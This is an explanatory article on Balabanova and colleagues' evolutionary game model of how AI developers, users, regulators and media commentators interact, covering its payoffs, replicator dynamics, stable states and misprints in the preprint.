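# Balabanova and colleagues' evolutionary game model of AI users, developers, regulators and media

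## What does the model describe, and where did it come from?

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, built a mathematical model of four groups whose choices together determine whether companies develop artificial intelligence safely. The groups are AI developers, the people who may use their products, the regulators who police the developers, and the journalists and other opinion leaders who advise the public on what to trust. The model uses evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in populations when those that earn more are copied more often. Their main suggestion is that journalism can push developers towards safety even where regulators do little or do not exist.

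### The problem and the four populations

A company that tests an AI system thoroughly, and delays its release until the results are good, spends more than a rival that skips the tests. Customers might reward the extra care if they could see it, but most can't tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one. The usual solution is to bring in a regulator, but inspections are also expensive, and a regulator can save money by skipping them. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, point out that this temptation grows when a government hands enforcement to private audit firms, which have their own profits to protect.

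Balabanova and colleagues give the members of each group two options. A developer builds AI either safely, at extra cost, or unsafely. A regulator either enforces the rules, at a cost, or doesn't. A commentator (they call this group the "commentariat") either pays for information that makes the recommendation correct or guesses and is sometimes wrong. A user either adopts AI only when a commentator recommends it or never adopts it, so no AI is sold without a recommendation.

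The authors ask when investigation by commentators leads developers to build safely, and when commentators, who also respond to incentives, will investigate at all. They also ask whether commentators would do more good by investigating developers or regulators. To compare the two, they wrote two versions of the model. Commentators investigate developers in Model I and regulators in Model II. If developers build safely in Model I without any enforcement, then publicity and lost customers are taking the place of legal penalties. The authors call this "soft" regulation and see it as a possible substitute for institutional AI regulation in the many regions that still have none.

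### Evolutionary game theory

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Classical game theory assumes that players calculate the best reply to what everyone else will do. John Maynard Smith and George R. Price founded evolutionary game theory in 1973 for use in biology, without assuming that players make such calculations.

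The evolutionary version replaces each single player with a population. For example, some developers build safely and the rest do not. They meet members of the other populations at random, and each strategy's average payoff depends on what those others are doing. Suppose careless developers currently earn 4 per encounter and careful ones 3.5. Occasionally a careful developer compares results with a careless one and switches, so the careless share grows. That changes what users and regulators earn from their own strategies, so those populations shift too, which may eventually change the payoff from carelessness. The theorist follows these changes until they settle or begin to repeat.

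Among animals, a better strategy spreads because those that use it leave more offspring. Among people, the "evolution" can be cultural, a change in beliefs and norms over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the theory's assumptions about rationality often suit social systems better than those of classical game theory. People don't need perfect foresight or complete information, but in cultural models they have to be aware of the strategies around them and able to identify the ones with higher payoffs, according to *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*.

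*Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, which applies evolutionary game theory to social norms, recommends it for routine choices and for situations in which people follow others without much analysis. That describes someone picking a chatbot fairly well, but it describes a large company setting its safety budget less well, and it is hard to speak of a "population" of regulators in a country that has only one. Still, classical and evolutionary analyses agree in many cases, including on the most important result of the model that came before this one.

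### The three-population model

Alalawi and colleagues modelled users, developers and regulators, but not media. In each encounter, one user meets one developer and one regulator. A user who adopts a safe product gains b_U, and a user who adopts an unsafe one gains ε times b_U, so ε measures how bad unsafe AI is for its users. At 0.2 they keep a fifth of the benefit, and below zero the product harms them. The developer earns b_P from a sale and pays c_P to make the product safe, whether or not it sells. A developer who sells an unsafe product pays a penalty u if the regulator enforces. The regulator receives funding b_R whenever the user adopts. Enforcing costs the regulator c_R, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further v.

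From these payoffs one can work out what a regulator gains by enforcing.

| User | Developer | Regulator enforces | Regulator does not | Gain from enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adopts | safe | b_R − c_R | b_R | −c_R |
| adopts | unsafe | b_R − c_R − v | b_R | −c_R − v |
| does not adopt | safe or unsafe | −c_R | 0 | −c_R |

Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who build safely and z the share of regulators who enforce. (Balabanova and colleagues reassign these letters. Their x is the share of commentators who investigate, y the users who follow, z the developers who build safely and w the regulators who enforce.) The loss c_R appears in every row. The extra loss v appears only when a user adopts an unsafe product, which happens in a fraction x(1 − y) of encounters. On average, then, enforcing brings the regulator

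−c_R − x(1 − y)v

and this is negative whatever the users and developers do. The funding b_R has cancelled out, because regulators receive it whether they enforce or not. The penalty u is missing too. Developers bear it, so a government that doubles the fines in its statute book leaves the regulator's own incentive exactly where it was. Imitation plays no essential part here: a perfectly rational regulator with these payoffs would also decline to enforce.

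The decline in enforcement changes what developers and users do. A developer's gain from building safely is uxz − c_P, the expected penalty avoided minus the cost of safety. With the values that Alalawi and colleagues use most, u = 1.5 and c_P = 0.5, developers gain from building safely only if more than a third of regulators enforce, even when every user adopts. As enforcement dies out, safety brings developers a cost and no benefit, so they stop building safely. Users are left with unsafe products, which they adopt if ε is above zero and refuse if it is below. The baseline model therefore ends with either everyone using unsafe AI or nobody using AI.

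Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. Under the first, the government pays a regulator a reward b_fo for each unsafe developer caught selling to a user. The regulator's gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v)

which can be positive if the reward is large enough. The weakness is that the reward depends on a supply of offenders. In one set of their calculations c_R is 0.5 and b_fo exceeds v by 1.5, so enforcing pays only while more than a third of encounters involve a user adopting an unsafe product. Once developers have cleaned up, regulators have nobody left to catch and stop spending money on looking. Unsafe developers then return, the rewards become worth chasing again, and the whole movement repeats. Alalawi and colleagues found such cycles when they solved the equations numerically, with users adopting AI throughout. From other starting points users never came to trust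 AI, and regulators and developers both gave up on safety.

No size of reward makes a lasting state out of full adoption, safe development and full enforcement, since in that state a regulator always saves c_R by stopping. (For products that harm users when unsafe, the authors also list as stable a state with full adoption, safe development and no enforcement. This looks like a slip. By their own formula a developer in that state gains c_P by dropping safety and risks no penalty.)

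The second remedy works through the users. Alalawi and colleagues replaced users who simply trust AI with users who adopt it only if the regulator has a good reputation, meaning that the regulator enforces. A regulator who does not enforce now loses the adoption, and the funding goes with it. The gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

and the new term, b_R x, does not depend on there being any offenders. When all developers are safe the last term vanishes, and enforcing still pays as long as b_R x is greater than c_R. With b_R = 4 and c_R = 0.5, it is enough that one user in eight is discerning in this way. The good state can therefore sustain itself. In simulations with 100 members in each population, Alalawi and colleagues found that conditional trust of this kind produced enforcement and safe development at the low regulation cost for every size of reward they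 tried, and whether or not unsafe AI harmed its users.

When regulation was expensive, discerning users were not enough to keep development safe. With c_R = 5, even a full population of them brings the regulator only 4, so enforcing loses money once developers are safe. Safe development then appeared only as a phase of a cycle when the rewards for catching offenders were high, and it did not appear at all if unsafe AI was harmful. Where unsafe AI still had some benefit, discerning users adopted less than unconditional users would have, because they were waiting for enforcement that regulators could not afford. This leaves them worse off in the model, but the payoffs don't include harm to third parties, so a reader who worries about such harm may not mind the lower adoption.

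All of this assumes that users can see which regulators do their job. Alalawi and colleagues assumed that every regulator's reputation is public before the game starts, and in their payoffs this information has no cost and is never wrong. That is a strong assumption, because a user who cannot judge an AI system is hardly better able to judge a regulator. In their discussion, they suggested that academics and commentators could tell users how effective regulation is, and proposed adding these groups to the model as another evolving population.

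Balabanova and colleagues made that addition for commentators. Information now takes effort to produce, and the people who supply it can cut corners much as regulators can, by guessing instead of investigating. Unlike the three-population model, this one also lets users reward or punish a developer's conduct whatever the regulator is doing, because commentators can examine developers directly, as they do in Model I.

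### Authors, funding and publication

Balabanova is named first because the 18 authors are listed alphabetically, apart from one slip over a double surname. The corresponding author is The Anh Han of Teesside University. Balabanova is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Birmingham's School of Mathematics, where Han and another author, Manh Hong Duong, jointly mentor her. The preprint has no statement of who did what, so the model is best treated as joint work. Nine of the 18 had already worked on the three-population model, which has 11 authors.

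Both groups of authors say they did the work during a workshop called "AI Governance Modelling", with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The sum was probably modest, since the acknowledgements to a simpler follow-up model, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), describe it as a mini-grant to Han for organising the workshop. Public research funders, including the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the European Research Council, also supported several of the four-population model's authors.

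The three-population model first appeared as a preprint in 2024. *Applied Mathematics and Computation* accepted it in July 2025 and printed it in January 2026 as *Trust AI regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2026), with a lightly revised abstract. The preprint of the four-population model is dated 12 March 2025. According to the University of Stirling's record of *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026), *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted a version on 29 April 2026 and published it online the next day, but the record still lists the preprint's identifier and has an identical abstract.

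## What does each group gain or lose, and how do strategies spread?

Balabanova and colleagues reused most of the payoffs from the three-population model and added a commentator between the product and the user. The letters x, y, z and w again stand for the shares of commentators who investigate, users who follow them, developers who build safely and regulators who enforce.

### The parameters

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
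|---|---|---|
| b_I | commentator's gain in reputation from a correct recommendation | varied, for example 1 or 5 |
| c_I | commentator's cost of investigating | 0.5 or 5 |
| c_w | commentator's loss of reputation from a wrong recommendation | 1 |
| p_w | probability that a guess is wrong | 0.5 |
| b_U | user's benefit from a safe product | 4 |
| ε | fraction of b_U that an unsafe product gives | 0.2, or −0.1 where unsafe AI does harm |
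| b_P | developer's income from a sale | 4 |
| c_P | developer's extra cost of safety | 0.5 |
| u | fine on a developer caught selling an unsafe product | 1.5 |
| b_R | regulator's funding when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_R | regulator's cost of enforcing | 0.5 or 5 |
| b_fo | regulator's reward for catching an unsafe developer | 1 |
| v | regulator's cost of punishing that developer | 0.5 |

Most of the values for users, developers and regulators come from Alalawi and colleagues. The units are arbitrary, because multiplying every payoff by ten would make the populations change faster without altering where they end up, but the proportions matter. A sale is worth eight times the cost of safety and the fine is three times that cost, so a developer loses more from a lost sale than from a fine. Setting p_w to 0.5 makes a guess no better than a coin toss.

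A commentator gains or loses reputation only if the user follows recommendations. If the user ignores them, a commentator who investigates still incurs the investigation cost c_I and gains nothing. If the user follows them, the commentator gains b_I for being right, whether the advice was to adopt the product or avoid it. This assumption is generous, because a user who avoids the product may never find out whether it was unsafe, so a justified warning could bring little credit in practice.

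### Payoffs in a single encounter

When the user follows the recommendation, a commentator earns b_I − c_I by investigating and an average of (1 − p_w)b_I − p_w c_w by guessing. The commentator affects the other three players' payoffs only because a favourable recommendation leads to a sale. If the probability of a favourable recommendation is a, their average payoffs are as follows.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
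|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | enforces | a b_U | a b_P − c_P | a b_R − c_R |
| safe | does not | a b_U | a b_P − c_P | a b_R |
| unsafe | enforces | a ε b_U | a(b_P − u) | a(b_R + b_fo − v) − c_R |
| unsafe | does not | a ε b_U | a b_P | a b_R |

These payoffs hold in both versions of the model. The versions differ in what the commentator looks at, and therefore in a.

| Model and situation | a if the commentator investigates | a if the commentator guesses |
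|---|---|---|
| Model I, safe developer | 1 | 1 − p_w |
| Model I, unsafe developer | 0 | p_w |
| Model II, regulator enforces | 1 | 1 − p_w |
| Model II, regulator does not | 0 | p_w |

In one example from Model I, a guessing commentator and a following user meet an unsafe developer and a regulator who enforces, with b_I = 5 and the lower costs, c_I = c_R = 0.5. Half the time, the guess is wrong and the user adopts. The commentator loses 1, the user gets 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, the developer gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the regulator gets 4 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4. The other half of the time, the guess is right and the user stays away. The commentator gains 5, the user and developer get nothing, and the regulator loses the 0.5 cost of enforcement. On average, the commentator earns 2, the user 0.4, the developer 1.25 and the regulator 1.75.

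The developer in this encounter would have earned 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 by building safely, which is 0.25 more than it did. The difference comes entirely from the fine, because a coin toss gives safe and unsafe developers the same chance of a sale. If the commentator investigates, the safe developer is certain to make the sale and earns 3.5, while the unsafe one earns nothing.

In Model II, the same investigator would have recommended the unsafe product after checking only that the regulator enforces. The developer would have earned 2.5 after the fine, compared with 3.5 for building safely. Enforcement in this model punishes an unsafe sale but doesn't prevent it, so the user still ends up with the unsafe product.

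### The replicator equation

To get from single encounters to whole populations, the authors use the replicator equation, which assumes that each population is very large. Let s be the share of a population that uses one of two strategies. That strategy earns f₁ on average and the other earns f₂. The share grows in proportion to its own size and to the amount by which f₁ exceeds the population's average payoff. That average is s f₁ + (1 − s)f₂, so the excess is (1 − s)(f₁ − f₂), and the growth rate is

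ds/dt = s(1 − s)(f₁ − f₂)

A strategy spreads when its payoff advantage, f₁ − f₂, is positive and declines when it is negative. The speed also depends on the factor s(1 − s), where s is the share of the population using the strategy. Imitation requires some members who use the strategy and others who don't, so it is fastest when the population is evenly divided. With an advantage of 1, a strategy at 50% grows at a rate of 0.25, while one at 1% grows at only about 0.01. A strategy that nobody uses cannot spread, even if it would have a higher payoff, because there is nobody to copy.

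Real populations are finite, and luck plays a part in them. For these the authors let a randomly chosen member A compare payoffs with another member B of the same population, and copy B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At their value of β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.5 raises the chance of copying from 50% to only about 51%. Small advantages still add up over many comparisons. If a single member of a population of 100 tries a strategy with that advantage while the other populations stay put, their formula gives it about a 5% chance of taking over completely. A strategy with no advantage has a 1% chance, and one with a disadvantage of 0.5 has about one chance in 3,000. The model also lets members occasionally switch at random, since imitation alone could never bring back a strategy that had died out.

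### The four payoff advantages in Model I

Averaging the payoffs over everyone a player might meet gives one advantage for each population. A commentator who investigates earns y b_I − c_I, and one who guesses earns y[(1 − p_w)b_I − p_w c_w]. The difference is the advantage of investigating:

y p_w(b_I + c_w) − c_I

A commentator who guesses wrong misses out on credit and loses reputation. Investigating prevents both losses, but they matter only if users are listening. Commentators who guess well have less reason to investigate, because p_w is then small. Commentators' incentive to investigate doesn't depend on z or w, so it is the same whether the industry is careful or reckless.

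For users, the advantage of following over never adopting is

b_U[z − (1 − x)p_w z + (1 − x)(1 − z)p_w ε]

The first term represents the safe products on offer, and the second subtracts those that guessers wrongly advise against. The third adds the unsafe products that guessers wrongly recommend, weighted by their value to the user. If ε is positive, following is never worse than refusing AI. Even at ε = −0.1, when every commentator guesses with 50/50 odds, following is better than refusing as long as more than one developer in eleven builds safely.

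The comparison leaves out a third kind of user, who adopts everything without consulting commentators. That user would earn b_U[z + ε(1 − z)]. When ε is positive, this is more than a follower earns, unless every developer is safe and no commentator gives wrong advice. With half the developers safe and half the commentators investigating, the standard values give 2.4 for adopting everything and 1.6 for following recommendations. In the main setting, users therefore follow recommendations partly because the model leaves out a more profitable option. The later two-population model in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* includes users who adopt everything.

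A developer's advantage from building safely is

y b_P − (1 − x)y p_w(2b_P − u w) − c_P

The 2 is there because a wrong guess does double damage to the incentive: it takes a sale away from a careful developer and gives one to a careless developer. The formula is easier to read with p_w = 0.5 and the other standard values put in, when it becomes

4xy + 0.75(1 − x)y w − 0.5

The first term is the income a developer gains from being safe when commentators investigate, and the second is the expected fine it avoids by being safe. As more commentators investigate, the first term grows and the second shrinks, because an unsafe developer who has been exposed sells nothing and so incurs no fine. Investigation therefore partly replaces enforcement here. If all commentators guess, only the fine remains, and avoiding it is worth at most 0.75.

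For regulators, the advantage of enforcing is

y(1 − x)(1 − z)p_w(b_fo − v) − c_R

The funding b_R cancels out, as it did in the three-population model without discerning users. Regulators can gain from enforcing only through the reward for catching offenders, and catching one requires a following user, a guessing commentator, an unsafe developer and a wrong guess, all in the same encounter. At the standard values the first term can't exceed 0.25, which is below even the lower enforcement cost, so regulators in Model I always do better by not enforcing.

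None of the four advantages depends on how common a strategy is within its own group. A developer's profit, for instance, does not depend on how many other developers cut corners, because each user meets one developer and has no rival product to choose. Developers influence each other only through imitation and through the responses of the other three groups, so the model has no race between developers in the ordinary sense.

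### What changes in Model II

The commentators' advantage stays the same when they investigate regulators, because a wrong report costs them as much as before. For developers, the advantage of building safely becomes

y w u[1 − (1 − x)p_w] − c_P

Recommendations now depend on the regulator's conduct, so careful and careless developers sell equally often. The income b_P therefore cancels out when their payoffs are compared, and the fine is the only incentive to be careful. If no regulator enforces the rules, a careful developer loses c_P and gets nothing in return, however many commentators investigate.

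Regulators acquire a motive that they lacked in Model I. Their advantage from enforcing is now

y b_R[1 − 2(1 − x)p_w] + y(1 − z)(b_fo − v)[1 − (1 − x)p_w] − c_R

The first term measures what a regulator risks by failing to enforce, since a bad report keeps users away and the regulator loses the funding that comes with adoption. At p_w = 0.5 this term is 4xy, so the threat grows in proportion to how common investigation is and disappears if everyone guesses. The second term is the reward for catching offenders, and it is the only one that shrinks as developers become safer.

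A follower's advantage is b_U[z + ε(1 − z)] multiplied by the probability of a favourable recommendation, which is w[1 − (1 − x)p_w] + (1 − w)(1 − x)p_w. Because the recommendation carries no information about the individual product, following it benefits the user exactly when indiscriminate adoption would, which is when the average product is worth having.

If every commentator investigates, x is 1 and the three formulas reduce to

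- b_U w[z + ε(1 − z)] for following,
- u y w − c_P for building safely,
- b_R y + (b_fo − v)y(1 − z) − c_R for enforcing.

These are the formulas that Alalawi and colleagues derived for discerning users, written with different letters. Their assumption that reputations are public and accurate is therefore the special case of Model II in which commentators never guess. The information is worse when x is smaller, and x can rise or fall.

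The populations change differently in the two models even when they start from the same point. In this example, half of each population initially uses the first of its two strategies, and b_I = 5 and c_I = c_R = 0.5 again.

| Payoff advantage of | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| investigating | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| following | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| building safely | 0.59 | −0.22 |
| enforcing | −0.47 | 0.59 |

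Each share initially changes at a quarter of the rate shown, because s(1 − s) is 0.25. In Model I, safe development spreads immediately while enforcement declines. In Model II, regulators respond first, and developers keep cutting corners on safety until enforcement and adoption are high enough for the fine to deter them.

### Misprints in the preprint

A few slips in the March 2025 preprint could mislead anyone who tries to reproduce the model. One sentence describes p_w as the probability that a guess is right, but p_w multiplies the penalty for error in the payoffs, so it must be the probability that a guess is wrong. The slip is easy to miss because the two probabilities are equal when p_w is 0.5. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* uses the opposite convention, with q for the probability of a correct recommendation.

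In the preprint, the regulators' replicator equation for both models also has the factor z(1 − z), which belongs in the developers' equation, instead of w(1 − w). As printed, the equation would keep the share of regulators who enforce from changing whenever all developers behaved alike, and could otherwise push that share below zero. The general equations and the stability calculations have the correct factor. In Model II, one term of the developers' equation also has an extra y, which makes no difference when all users follow or none do.

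## When does the model predict safe development?

When both models start with evenly divided populations, safe development grows at once in Model I but shrinks at first in Model II. These early trends don't show where the populations end up, so Balabanova and colleagues examined the corner states, in which everyone within each population does the same thing. Four populations with two strategies each give 16 corners, which the authors write as (x, y, z, w). At (1,1,1,0), for example, all commentators investigate, all users follow, all developers build safely and no regulator enforces.

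### The stability test

Every corner is a resting point, because imitation cannot spread a strategy that nobody uses. A corner is stable if, in each of the four populations, a few members who switched strategies would get lower payoffs.

Under the replicator equation, a small deviation in a share s near a corner grows at rate F if s is 0 at the corner and −F if s is 1, where F is the payoff advantage of the first strategy. Small deviations in the other populations don't affect this growth at first, because the factor s(1 − s) is zero at the corner. The corner is therefore stable if all four populations' growth rates are negative, and unstable if any of them is positive.

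A mixed state, such as one in which 60% of developers build safely, can be a resting point, but it doesn't pull the populations back after a disturbance. This follows from a theorem given in Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*. Under the replicator equation for several populations, a resting point attracts the states around it only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who switched strategy alone would do worse. Strict equilibria are always corners, where all members of each population play the same strategy.

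### Safe development when the media investigate

In Model I the main safe state is (1,1,1,0). A commentator who starts guessing there saves c_I but loses p_w(b_I + c_w) on average. A user who stops following loses b_U. A developer who drops safety saves c_P and loses a sale worth b_P, because the commentator exposes the product. A regulator who begins enforcing pays c_R and catches nobody. The state is therefore stable when

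p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I and b_P > c_P

The standard values meet the second condition easily. The fine u does not appear at all.

The preprint's summary list gives these two conditions for (1,1,0,1), a state with unsafe developers and active regulators. This must be a mistake, because in the preprint's table of eigenvalues (the growth rates of small deviations), the regulators' eigenvalue at (1,1,0,1) is c_R, which is positive, so that state is never stable. The conditions match the table's row for (1,1,1,0).

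No corner of Model I with safe developers and active regulators is stable. As in the three-population model with rewards, regulators have nobody to catch once every developer is safe, so each saves c_R by stopping. The same problem appears in the inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement in which citizens choose whether to commit crimes and inspectors choose whether to inspect. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, show that when all citizens obey the law and all inspectors inspect, criminals cannot invade but inspectors who don't inspect can. Crime then becomes worthwhile again, and the two populations cycle endlessly. Model I avoids the return of crime because a careless developer still loses the sale after all regulators have stopped.

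In Model II, where commentators report on regulators, the safe state is (1,1,1,1). A regulator who stops enforcing gets a bad report and loses the funding b_R. A developer who drops safety still makes the sale but pays the fine. Besides profitable investigation, the state needs

b_R > c_R and u > c_P

With c_R = 0.5, both conditions hold easily, since b_R is 4, u is 1.5 and c_P is 0.5. With c_R = 5, enforcement costs more than the funding it protects, and the safe state is no longer stable. In Model I, a higher c_R only gives regulators another reason to stay idle, so (1,1,1,0) is as stable as before. This fits the paper's numerical solutions, in which the two models behaved alike except when investigation had a low cost and enforcement a high one.

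In Model II, the equations imply that when c_I = 0.5 and c_R = 5, regulators always lose at least 0.5 by enforcing. Enforcement therefore dies out, and safe development dies out with it. Commentators then correctly report that no regulator is enforcing, and nobody buys AI. Users who follow this advice earn zero, the same as users who always refuse AI, so they have no reason to stop following it. From an even start with b_I = 5 and ε = 0.2, roughly 70% of users end up following advice that is always negative.

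### What investigation has to earn

Both safe states depend on p_w(b_I + c_w) exceeding c_I. At the standard values p_w = 0.5 and c_w = 1, this becomes

(b_I + 1)/2 > c_I

When the cost of investigation is 0.5, any positive b_I is enough. When it is 5, b_I must exceed 9, well above the values of 1 and 5 used in the paper's numerical solutions. Only the sum of a commentator's credit for a correct recommendation (b_I) and penalty for a wrong one matters here, so raising the penalty from 1 to 6 would lower the threshold for b_I from 9 to 4.

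These figures assume that every user follows recommendations. Otherwise, investigating is worthwhile only if y, the share of users who do, is greater than c_I divided by p_w(b_I + c_w). For c_I = 0.5, this threshold is a sixth of users when b_I is 5 and half of them when b_I is 1. With c_I = 5 and b_I = 10, investigation can persist once it is universal, but it won't spread until 91% of users follow recommendations.

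If investigating brings commentators no net benefit and unsafe AI still has some value for users, the standard values lead to (0,1,0,0), where commentators guess, users follow them, developers build unsafely and regulators do nothing. With c_I = 5 and b_I = 5, the average payoffs in Model I are as follows:

| | Unsafe state (0,1,0,0) | Safe state (1,1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| commentator | 2 | 0 |
| user | 0.4 | 4 |
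| developer | 2 | 3.5 |
| regulator | 2 | 4 |

Users, developers and regulators would together gain 7.1 per encounter from the safe state, while commentators would lose 2. Paying commentators slightly more than 2 for each investigation would make investigating worthwhile and leave the other three groups much better off, but nobody in the model can make that payment.

### How good the guesses are

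Journalists who don't investigate may still be right more often than the standard 50% of the time, if only because they have some idea of which companies have been careless before. Suppose they are right 60% of the time, so p_w is 0.4. In Model I, a safe developer then makes a sale in 60% of encounters and an unsafe one in 40%. With no fines, the safe developer earns 0.6 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.9 and the unsafe one earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so building safely is more profitable even though nobody investigates.

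The authors' eigenvalue tables therefore allow a second safe state in each model. Neither state is in their summary lists, and the conditions and numbers here are calculations from the tables, not findings that Balabanova and colleagues report. In Model I, (0,1,1,0) is stable when investigation is unprofitable and

b_P(1 − 2p_w) > c_P

In Model II, (0,1,1,1) is stable when investigation is unprofitable and

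b_R(1 − 2p_w) > c_R and u(1 − p_w) > c_P

The factor 1 − 2p_w is the chance that a guesser recommends a good developer (or regulator) minus the chance that the guesser recommends a bad one. At p_w = 0.5, the factor is zero and both safe states disappear.

The next table shows which values of p_w make a safe corner stable in Model I, with the other parameters at their standard values.

| c_I | b_I | Safe, commentators guess | Safe, commentators investigate | No stable safe corner |
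|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | below 0.25 | above 0.25 | – |
| 0.5 | 5 | below 0.083 | above 0.083 | – |
| 5 | 5 | below 0.4375 | above 0.833 | 0.4375 to 0.833 |
| 5 | 10 | below 0.4375 | above 0.455 | 0.4375 to 0.455 |

When the cost of investigation is low, the quality of guesses affects who disciplines developers but not whether they develop safely. When the cost is high, there is a range of p_w in which guesses are too poor to discipline developers but not poor enough to make investigation worthwhile. With c_I = 5 and b_I = 5, this gap runs from 0.4375 to 0.833, which includes the standard coin toss (p_w = 0.5). Model II has the same gap when c_R = 0.5, because b_R and c_R then have the same values as b_P and c_P. When c_R = 5, Model II has no stable safe corner at any p_w.

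The safe range above 0.833 is implausible, because someone whose guesses are wrong more than five times in six could do very well by recommending the opposite. If values above 0.5 are unrealistic for this reason, then commentators gain most from investigating, and their guesses do least to keep developers safe, when those guesses are no better than a coin toss. The model's heavy dependence on investigation is therefore partly due to the choice of p_w = 0.5, and a press that made moderately well-informed guesses would need to investigate less than the paper's simulations suggest.

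Users still earn less when commentators guess. At p_w = 0.4 in the state (0,1,1,0), every product is safe but commentators wrongly advise against 40% of them, so a user who follows their advice earns 2.4 instead of 4.

### Unsafe adoption and no adoption

The list below contains every stable corner, based on the eigenvalue tables with a few misprints corrected. "Investigation pays" means that p_w(b_I + c_w) is greater than c_I.

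| Model | Corner | Outcome | Investigation pays? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (1,1,1,0) | safe | yes | b_P > c_P |
| I | (0,1,1,0) | safe | no | b_P(1 − 2p_w) > c_P |
| I | (0,1,0,0) | unsafe | no | ε > 0; b_P(1 − 2p_w) < c_P; p_w(b_fo − v) < c_R |
| I | (0,1,0,1) | unsafe, with fines | no | ε > 0; b_P(1 − 2p_w) + p_w u < c_P; p_w(b_fo − v) > c_R |
| II | (1,1,1,1) | safe | yes | u > c_P; b_R > c_R |
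| II | (0,1,1,1) | safe | no | u(1 − p_w) > c_P; b_R(1 − 2p_w) > c_R |
| II | (0,1,0,0) | unsafe | no | ε > 0; b_R(1 − 2p_w) + (b_fo − v)(1 − p_w) < c_R |
| II | (0,1,0,1) | unsafe, with fines | no | ε > 0; u(1 − p_w) < c_P; b_R(1 − 2p_w) + (b_fo − v)(1 − p_w) > c_R |
| II | (1,1,0,1) | unsafe, with fines | yes | ε > 0; u < c_P; b_R + b_fo − v > c_R |
| both | (0,0,0,0) | no adoption | either | ε < 0 |

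The preprint's list of conditions for Model I omits ε > 0 at (0,1,0,0), although the table implies it. Without that condition, the list would imply that users adopt products that harm them. In the three states with fines, developers pay the fine because it costs them less than safety would, and regulators earn enough from catching them to keep enforcing the rules.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same three outcomes (safe adoption, unsafe adoption and no adoption) with a different model. Its users deal with the same developer repeatedly and can check the developer's conduct themselves, at a cost. Safe adoption in that model requires fines larger than the cost of safety, as in Model II, and a checking cost low enough for users to check at least occasionally.

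The no-adoption state is stable as long as unsafe AI harms its users. Nobody follows recommendations in this state, so an investigator has no audience, a careful developer has no customers and a regulator has nothing to police. The first user to follow them would be relying on guesses about unsafe products and would lose 0.2 on average at ε = −0.1. Bigger fines, bigger rewards and cheaper investigation all leave the state stable.

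It can be stable at the same parameter values as a safe state, in which case the starting point determines which one the system reaches. In Model I, with ε = −0.1, b_I = 5 and c_I = c_R = 0.5, both (1,1,1,0) and (0,0,0,0) are stable. The advantages at two starting points, each with half the regulators enforcing, are as follows.

| Start | Investigating | Following | Building safely |
|---|---|---|---|
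| half investigate, half follow, half build safely | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| 10% investigate, 10% follow, 5% build safely | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.43 |

From the first starting point, all three shares rise and reinforce one another until development is safe. From the second, they all fall, and each fall reduces the incentive for the other two behaviours, until nobody uses AI. A country where few people trust the press and few developers are careful could be stuck there even if its incentives would support safe AI once established. In the simpler model of *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, where unsafe products also harm users, 38.6% of the starting states tested led to the equivalent trap.

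### Mixed states and cycles

At a resting point where all four populations mix strategies, all four payoff advantages must be zero. Balabanova and colleagues prove that Model I has no such point if v is greater than b_fo or if ε lies between 0 and 1. When v is greater than b_fo, enforcing always lowers a regulator's payoff. When ε lies between 0 and 1, even unsafe AI is worth having, so following recommendations always brings users some benefit and their payoff advantage cannot be zero. The main setting, ε = 0.2, meets the second condition. At ε = −0.1 neither condition holds, but at the other standard values enforcing still always lowers a regulator's payoff in Model I, so there is again no such point.

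For other parameter values, each model has at most two candidate mixed points, and Balabanova and colleagues could not determine algebraically whether these lie in the possible range. They drew 10,000 random sets of parameters and counted the mixed points numerically. They describe the probability of finding one in Model II as fairly low. The draws kept c_I, c_P and c_R between 0 and 1, so the search does not cover the settings in which investigation or enforcement costs 5.

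Bauer and colleagues give a theorem showing that a mixed point could not attract the populations. A more important limit is that Balabanova and colleagues tested only the 16 corners for stability, although they found other resting points in which only some populations are mixed. A corner test cannot detect populations that keep cycling or that settle along an edge where one group is indifferent, as users are in Model II when enforcement is too expensive.

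A small change to the standard values produces such a cycle in Model I. When c_I = b_I = 5, c_R = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and the reward b_fo is raised from 1 to 2.5, investigation dies out and all users come to follow the guessers. Regulators then do better by enforcing only while more than half of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by building safely only while more than two-thirds of regulators enforce. No corner is stable, and developers and regulators cycle just as citizens and inspectors do in the inspection game.

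Ishikawa and Fontanari show that in such cycles the average crime rate depends on the inspectors' costs and rewards, not on the penalty. In this model, half of developers are therefore unsafe on average, whatever the fine. Doubling u would halve the average share of regulators who enforce without changing the products' average safety. This result holds for very large populations. In finite populations, where chance can eliminate a rare strategy, Ishikawa and Fontanari found that very high penalties did suppress crime.

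## Do simulations, language models and a simpler model agree?

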